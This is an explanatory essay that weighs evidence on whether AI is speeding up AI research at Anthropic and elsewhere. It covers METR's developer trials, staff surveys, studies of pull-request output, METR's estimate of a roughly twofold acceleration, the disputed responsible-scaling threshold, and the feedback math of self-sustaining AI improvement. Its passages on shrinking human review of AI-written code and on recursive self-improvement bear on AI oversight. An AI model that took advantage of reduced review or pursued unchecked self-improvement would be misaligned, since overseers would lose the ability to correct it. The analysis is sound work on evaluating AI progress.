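In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a participant who worked on a browser engine written in JavaScript.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

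The slowdown result is dated because it concerns models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. Even at the time, METR (2025) worried that readers would take it to mean that AI tools weren't useful in general. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result matters more now, because so many later figures are self-estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

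METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

If developers withhold a few tasks from a trial, the results can leave out most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, and eight others that take two hours each either way. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial shows no speedup.

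METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Other participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". As the tools improve, the results of this kind of trial become more interesting, but the trial gets harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without the tools.

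### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

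AI can speed up work much more than it increases the value of what gets done, as an example from METR shows. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends the other 36 hours as before. The same output would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.9x. But without AI, the academic would not have built the website and would have spent those four hours on other work. If the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, there is no gain in value.

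Even the value answers may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean toward people with strong views about AI.

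### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's first polls of its own staff covered fewer than 20 people each, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A Slack poll for Claude Mythos Preview reached 130 people, and in March 2026 the median respondent reported about 4x the output. In October, users of the best internal model reported 12x, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Because the October figure is an average and not a median like the March one, a few very high estimates could account for part of the rise.

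METR criticized one of the early surveys in May 2026. Anthropic had used it in a risk report to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It concluded that the results gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk", though it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case rested substantially on material outsiders can't see, including the survey itself.

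The same faults would weaken a survey that pointed toward rapid acceleration. Infobae reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

METR also suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of speed on the tasks they do now, including many they took on only because AI made them quick. A person who spent 15 hours of a 40-hour week on work like the academic's website, and saved no time on the rest, could truthfully report being about 12 times as fast. METR recommends asking about value instead, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

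### From code to finished software

Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each engineer merged. The company didn't limit the use of its AI tools, so this is a favorable case for finding gains from AI.

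Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company over those months. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with others there in the same month, AI was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods found average gains since adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The team argues that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, as this one seemed to.

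The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues say these checks "do not show the value of the added code".

The extra code also needed review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss faults that take a long time to appear.

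*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed software through later stages on its way to users. The study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

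| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits accompanied a 30% rise in releases. This comparison slightly understates AI's effect, since one release can contain many improvements. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. They found more new apps, but no increase in people's total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, including the code that AI labs use to train their models.

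Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, stages of the work where people are still as slow as before. They summarize it with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Their estimate for AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is low. Suppose one stage of production depends equally on code, *c*, and human work, *h*, both measured relative to their earlier amounts. At that elasticity, the standard formula is

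output = (0.5*c*^(−3) + 0.5*h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *h* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

### From one researcher to a whole lab

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to follow the chain inside Anthropic, starting from the company's eightfold increase in merged code per person. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is then

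8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

times what it was. But research also needs computing power, and eight times as much code doesn't come with any chips. For this step Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which the speed of R&D depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, the lab speeds up by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times.

The starting figure, an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code, may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, correcting for it reduces the rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then estimates that researchers produce 1.8 to 2.1 times as much, using a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. By Greenblatt's formula, the lab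 would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. But AI surely helps with some work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on about 2.5x for researchers, and others at METR disagree with him.

The formula also gives a rough check on the October polls. If researchers really produced 12 times as much, the lab should progress nearly four times as fast, about double the acceleration that METR measured. The different baselines explain part of the gap, and staff overestimates could easily explain the rest.

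Kwa disagrees with Demirer and colleagues about how rigid the bottlenecks are. He argues that an elasticity as low as 0.3 would imply, absurdly, that code at Anthropic had become over 100 times faster to produce and that researchers there spent under 4% of their time on it. He thinks the true value is at least 0.5. His argument assumes that people write the extra code because the research needs it. Kwa admits that many may write it because it takes little effort or is fun. If so, the eightfold rise in code is much weaker evidence about the elasticity.

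### Reviewers, chips and training runs

Amdahl's law is stricter than Greenblatt's formula because it treats the work that AI doesn't speed up as fixed. If 80% of a lab's work runs ten times faster, the lab's work as a whole runs about 3.6 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). If only 50% does, the overall speedup is about 1.8 times.

Making the fast part even faster doesn't help much. If 80% of the work is sped up, going from ten times faster to a hundred on that part raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work instead raises it to 5.3. A lab whose agents already code very quickly should therefore care less about making them faster than about what other work they can do.

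Faster coding does not shorten the wait for training runs. If each experiment takes a day to write and a day to run, a series of ten that each depend on the result of the one before takes 20 days. If an agent writes the code ten times faster, the series still takes 11 days. A lab can run independent experiments at the same time, but only if it has enough chips. If all its researchers write experiments ten times faster, they can fill ten times as many chips.

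Human attention is running short too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call it the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, the agents that staff were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even outside technical jobs, reading everything one's agents wrote would have taken half the week. People increasingly use AI sessions to set up and supervise other agents. Such "meta-work" grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

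Business Today also reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the same figure as 80% of session *delays*, which is a weaker claim. If Business Today's version is right, even an infinitely fast model would shorten the average session by only a fifth. The waiting itself isn't a great loss, because an idle agent costs little, but extra agents add little when nobody has time to answer them. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

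### Reorganizing around the bottleneck

The usual reply is that a lab can change how it works. If people can't review all the code, AI can review it. If a process has too many approvals, managers can remove some.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. These are customers' impressions, collected by the company that sells them the product. But He and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s also raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked.

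At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain from AI was about 1.5x three months after a developer started using it and 2.0x after nine. People and teams may need time to adapt, or, more simply, the models may have improved over those months, but they couldn't separate the two explanations. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A lab that can rebuild its systems to suit agents may therefore gain more, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

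The shift to AI review removed a bottleneck at the company, but it also meant that fewer people read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% when the comparison included only repositories that were active throughout. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024. In a lab, skipping review could let a subtle error into an expensive training run.

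A shortage of compute is harder to work around than a shortage of review, because changing procedures doesn't create more chips. A lab can still get more from the chips it has by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on small models first, or speeding up kernels, and AI can help with all three. The lab can also buy more chips. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes R&D about 1.6 times faster without any AI help. In its November report, METR saw no sign that limits on experiment compute, training compute, algorithms or data would stop progress over the following 12 months. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Even if progress continues, a shortage of chips can still keep it from going much faster.

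The other reply is right that counting time saved on old tasks misses work that nobody would have done before, and some of that work is valuable, such as Claude's 800 fixes to Anthropic's API. But the value of the typical case has rough limits. The academic's website takes four hours now and would have taken 120 by hand. If someone who makes sensible choices builds it now but didn't before, it is worth at least four hours of ordinary work but less than 120. In a survey about speed, it counts as the full 120.

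Kwa lists cases from METR that are probably near the bottom of such a range, including a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. A decisive experiment that a lab could not otherwise have run would be near the top. The public figures don't show how much of the new work at Anthropic or OpenAI is of either kind. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who can see far more than the public figures, wrote in reply to METR's November report that AI is speeding up research there, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

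## Is progress inside a lab speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Code counts and staff polls measure a lab's progress only indirectly. A more direct way is to test the lab's models in the order it built them and see how fast the scores rise. Outsiders can do this only with released models, and by late 2026 Anthropic had newer ones that it used only internally. METR included those too in its assessment of November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the increase is probably due to AI. Benchmark data support the estimate of the speedup, but attributing most of it to AI is mostly a judgment.

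### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and data on which staff were credited with particular advances. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, which covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration met with METR often and helped with the analysis.

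METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, so the scores come from Anthropic. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for data, and did in a few cases. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but any flaw in how Anthropic ran its tests would affect the results. Anthropic had mixed incentives, because signs of fast progress may please investors before a stock market listing but also invite criticism that the company is moving too fast.

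Most of the METR staff on the project believe Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a goal and success test fixed in advance) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and METR says significant disagreement remains within the team. They drew on the benchmark scores and on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

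### Estimating a change of slope

The benchmark part uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple way to estimate a change of pace is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet in October 2025. Let *t* be the time in years since then, with negative values for earlier models. The fitted score is

*a* + *bt* before October 2025, and *a* + *rbt* after it

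Here *b* is the old rate in points per year, and *r* is the acceleration. If models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, *r* is 1.9.

METR's main estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's explanation that this means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

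The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. When METR varied the difficulty assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

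The difficulty assumption matters this much because an index has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 160 equals a rise from 140 to 150 only if the index has spaced its harder and easier questions correctly. Suppose each point above the October 2025 level were worth two-thirds of a point below it. An acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.3. At 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

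METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. If the recent rate is the same in both calculations, the earlier rate must be about 36% higher in the all-developer one, since 1.9/1.4 is 1.36. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its progress before October 2025 was faster than measured and 1.9 is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make the mixed comparison misleading.

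Anthropic may also have been catching up. A lab that adopts methods its rivals already use can improve quickly for a while without doing research faster. Including the rivals' models would reduce that effect, which is a reason to take the 1.4 figure seriously.

### A single jump or a lasting change?

With only a few models to compare, a one-time jump in performance is easy to mistake for a lasting change of pace. Suppose a lab usually gains 10 points a year, and one unusually good model in April adds 5 more. In the year to October, the lab gains 15 points, or 1.5 times its usual pace. It would have gained 7.5 points since April if its pace had really risen that much, but only 5 if it had returned to its usual pace. That 2.5-point difference is hard to see in one or two noisy scores.

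Zvi says that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

The unreleased models weaken that argument. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR could place them on the same timeline as released models by using the date when each became available to most employees.

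Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical and safety document released with the model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Those models also made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a single jump. However, Anthropic trained all three within a few months, so they may share the same advance, which would make them weaker evidence of a lasting change than three unrelated models.

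Internal access could make progress look faster even without any change in research. If a lab released every model exactly three months after its staff could use it, the public trend would be three months late but equally steep. If the delay grew from three months to six, the public trend would look flatter than the internal one. Outsiders who follow releases could miss an acceleration at a lab that has started holding models back longer.

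Public data show an earlier acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to results from 2023 onward and used cross-validation to compare how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up, relative to a single straight line, on three of its four measures: the public ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of math benchmarks.

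The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch adds that several other accelerating curves fit any single measure well, so it can't determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch's result is a reason not to infer the cause of faster progress from the slope of a graph of scores. The industry's progress sped up around the time that developers found a better kind of model, but the graph would look much the same if AI help with research had been the cause.

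Reasoning models could also explain part of Anthropic's low starting rate. Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, eleven months into METR's 19-month baseline period. Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress doubled that month and then stayed constant. The baseline average would be (11 × 1 + 8 × 2)/19, or 1.42 times the original rate. Progress after October 2025 would be 2/1.42, or 1.4 times the baseline average, even though the rate didn't change in October. A one-time jump in capability in February 2025 would have raised the baseline average and made this effect smaller. The example assumes that Epoch's industry-wide pattern holds for Anthropic, which it may not.

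### How METR ruled out training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It had records of this compute in many areas of Anthropic's work. Compute is the obvious alternative explanation because models usually improve when developers train them with more of it.

Compute could explain the acceleration only if its own growth had sped up, say from tripling each year to growing tenfold each year. If a lab triples its training compute every year, the extra compute contributes as much to the old rate of progress as to the new one. Anthropic could therefore have kept adding chips, and those chips could have contributed a lot to its progress, without causing the acceleration.

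Ruling out compute also means that the rest of the lab's progress must have sped up by more than the total did. Let *k* be the share of the old pace that came from growth in compute, and suppose that this contribution hasn't changed. For the total to double, everything else must become

(2 − *k*)/(1 − *k*)

times as fast. If half the old progress came from compute, the other half has to triple. If a quarter did, the remaining three quarters have to speed up about 2.3 times. AI 2027's progress multiplier refers only to algorithmic progress, so a doubling of overall progress doesn't correspond to a multiplier of 2.

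Many people with relevant knowledge hadn't expected anything like a tripling. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

But training compute is only one possible cause. Anthropic could have spent more compute on experiments, hired more or better researchers, or had several good ideas in a row. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

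### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It calls this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and the figure does not come from a published formula.

The reasoning is partly by elimination. Training compute has been excluded, so something else must explain the faster progress, and AI use at Anthropic grew enormously over the same months. METR also had a plausible account of how AI could speed up progress. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged staff from trying some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although it gives little weight to the staff polls in which people reported being 12 times as productive.

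Each of these has an obvious weakness. AI use grew at the same time as the company, so the timing can't separate Claude's effect from that of new hires. Trying more ideas helps only if some of the extra ones work and the people testing them can tell which. Interviews that are "consistent with" a doubling are weak evidence for it, since they might also be consistent with an increase by a factor of 1.4. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

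The 80% also applies only to October 2026, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the measured 1.9, which describes the whole year since October 2025. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution grew over time. Consistent with METR's view, Anthropic attributed the gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human efforts, without giving details. If AI's share of the extra speed rose steadily from 30% to 80% over the year, its average share would be 55%.

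The best test would be to take AI away from part of the lab and see what happened. No lab has published such a test, and METR's trials with software developers suggest it would be hard to find people willing to take part.

### Is AI's factor 1.8 or 1.67?

Even if METR's two central estimates are exactly right, they don't determine how much faster AI makes the lab. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase.

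If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, adding AI's contribution to the old pace gives 1.8, which is how fast Anthropic would be if only AI help had changed. Subtracting that contribution from the current pace leaves 1.2, so Anthropic is 2/1.2, or 1.67, times as fast as it would be without the increase in AI help.

The two answers differ because gains that add up to a doubling don't produce a doubling when multiplied as separate speedups. If AI made the lab 1.8 times as fast and other changes made it 1.2 times as fast, together they would make it 2.16 times as fast, which is more than the doubling METR found. Assigning AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a third answer, 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

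The table repeats both calculations for other values of the total, with AI's share fixed at 80%.

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's share | Old pace plus AI's share | Current pace ÷ pace without AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

The last column is better for estimating what would vanish if staff had no AI help, because it compares the lab as it is with the same lab minus AI. But it leaves out the effect of the AI help Anthropic's staff already had between March 2024 and October 2025, which is included in the "old pace". If that help had made the lab 20% faster, then today's pace with no AI at all would be 1.2/1.2, or 1, and AI's full factor would be 2.

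Twenty percent may be too high for that period, because AI tools slowed down the experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial. With 5%, the full factor would be 1.75. The uncertainty about the total and the 80% matters more than these differences, but the choice of calculation becomes important when deciding whether AI's contribution has reached 2.

### What the doubling leaves out

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. This limitation is serious because agents did much worse on research questions without a score than on those with one.

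The index could also rise faster because of which tasks labs choose to train on. Labs can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can grade. If Anthropic had shifted its training toward such tasks in late 2025, scores on similar tests would have risen faster, even if its overall research pace had stayed the same. METR had data on reinforcement learning and may have been able to check this, but readers can't.

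METR also lists reasons it could be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates have increased further in recent months, so an average over the past year may be too low for October. Growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. If Anthropic automates more of its R&D, progress could speed up further.

People still do most of the research. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to Brinsa, the early signs came from some parts of model training. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to the report, summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

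A lab can apparently double its pace while people remain in charge of the research. In May, METR criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking this possibility. Half a year later, METR thinks it has probably found such an acceleration at Anthropic.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

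Zvi notes that METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. Readers therefore can't see most of the reasoning behind METR's tentative finding that no major bottleneck lies just ahead.

Zvi reads METR as implying that the AECI data are only the part of the case it was allowed to make. That may be right, because METR's overall estimate of 2 is slightly higher than the measured 1.9, and METR presumably wouldn't have settled on it if the redacted evidence had clearly contradicted it. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

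McCandlish argues that the details could help other labs go faster. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he says this would worsen the risks that METR is concerned about, and he also cites commercial sensitivity. He calls the decision a tradeoff, thinks Anthropic made the right choice, and says the company is still weighing it.

The safety argument is a good reason to keep training methods secret. It is less convincing for broad totals, such as how fast headcount grew. Publishing those would help readers judge the 80% without revealing to competitors how to train a better model. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for more information.

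Future reports may be easier to check. On October 15, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware, and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments without prior approval, and that Anthropic will limit its redactions to areas such as customer data, privileged information, and certain details of model architecture. This is a much narrower power than the right to remove anything non-public. It might still have allowed Anthropic to redact the evidence missing from the November report, depending on how much of that evidence concerned architecture.

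### Anthropic's threshold of 2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI R&D, and the dispute is about whether the speedup has reached a factor of 2. METR calls this an early warning threshold. At twice the pace, a lab and its evaluators have half as long to understand one level of capability before the next arrives.

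The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous its models are, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

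METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since these methods can't measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. The confidence interval for METR's own estimate is more than 40 times as wide as that difference. Anthropic's sentence was accurate about its central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well below the threshold. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

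In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out alongside the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further in a statement that Zvi quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her statement is about November and METR's review is about July, so the two don't contradict each other.

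The published estimates vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public Risk Report, August 2026 | Below 2 | Anthropic's judgment of how much AI speeds up its research |
| Private Risk Report, August 2026 | 1.97 | METR's calculation from one leading indicator |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models |
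| METR's assessment, all developers | 1.4 | Index scores, including other companies' models |
| METR's assessment, Anthropic only | 1.9 | AECI scores, including newer unreleased models |
| METR's assessment, overall | About 2 | The team's judgment from all the evidence |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 over the autumn is weak evidence that the acceleration was itself increasing. The first figure was a lower limit ("at least 1.5"), and the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models to the data. The 1.97 figure, which is higher than all three, came before them.

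The dispute also depends on which speedup has to reach 2. METR's central estimate of 2 is for the total acceleration, whatever its cause, while Anthropic's sentence in August was about how much AI speeds up research. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, and that contribution is 80% of the extra speed, then AI's factor is 1.8 or 1.67, depending on the calculation, and the company is still below the threshold. For AI's factor to reach 2, the total would have to reach 2.25 or about 2.67, respectively. If the comparison is with a lab that has no AI help at all, the factor could already be close to 2.

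Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable if a doubling of the total is enough, but less certain if AI alone has to account for the doubling. Anthropic's statement that it was below 2 in August could also have been correct, though by a margin too small to verify.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic's forthcoming analysis would also explain where the company stands relative to its policy and set out new steps to strengthen safety and security. To settle the dispute, Anthropic would have to specify which quantity must reach 2, over what period, and compared with what baseline.

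## When does AI help become a self-sustaining loop?

Even if AI explains most of the doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic, it may only be helping to make its own successors, as many good tools have long done. Programmers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, to build the compiler's next version. Engineers use software running on existing chips to design new ones, which then run that software faster.

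These loops have limits. An optimizing compiler can speed itself up by compiling its own source code, but a second pass changes nothing, because the faster copy follows the same rules and produces the same program. Chips kept improving for decades, but only because the industry kept increasing its research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

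AI could be different in kind from a tool like a compiler because it can itself do AI research. A better compiler doesn't create more compiler engineers. But as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the amount of AI labor a lab has is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. A lab that halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher can therefore run twice as many on the same chips. AI can also take on new parts of the research as it improves, whereas a compiler's task stays the same.

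Whether this difference matters depends on how strong the effect is. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI in their formal work because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy. They look instead for the point of "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI systems can speed up AI progress even if the lab adds no staff, computing power or other outside resources.

### The feedback condition

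Every advance gives the lab better AI, which adds to its research effort. But it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more effort to find. The loop sustains itself only if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers. In simpler notation than theirs, the condition is

gain = *k* × *e* × *r* > 1

- *k* measures how much better algorithms improve the models. It is the number of points that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises for each 100% improvement in algorithmic efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency here means how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given capability. The estimate is 6.5, so a 1% improvement adds 0.065 points and a tenfold one adds about 15.
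- *e* measures how much better models help research. It is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments.
- *r* is the return to research. If effort rises permanently by 1%, algorithms eventually end up *r*% better than they would otherwise have been.

The value of *r* reflects the growing difficulty of research. If ideas didn't get harder to find, constant effort would keep algorithms improving at a constant percentage rate. But research effort has roughly tripled each year, as has algorithmic efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1.

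Algorithms that are 1% better add 0.065 points to the index. If *e* = 0.1, those points raise research effort by 0.65%, which eventually makes algorithms another 0.65% better. The gain is 0.65, so each round adds less than the one before.

Suppose a lab permanently hires enough extra staff to make its algorithms 10 units better than they would otherwise have been. The table shows the effects for two different gains. It presents the rounds as separate steps, though in a real lab they overlap.

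| Round | Added, gain 0.5 | Total, gain 0.5 | Added, gain 1.2 | Total, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
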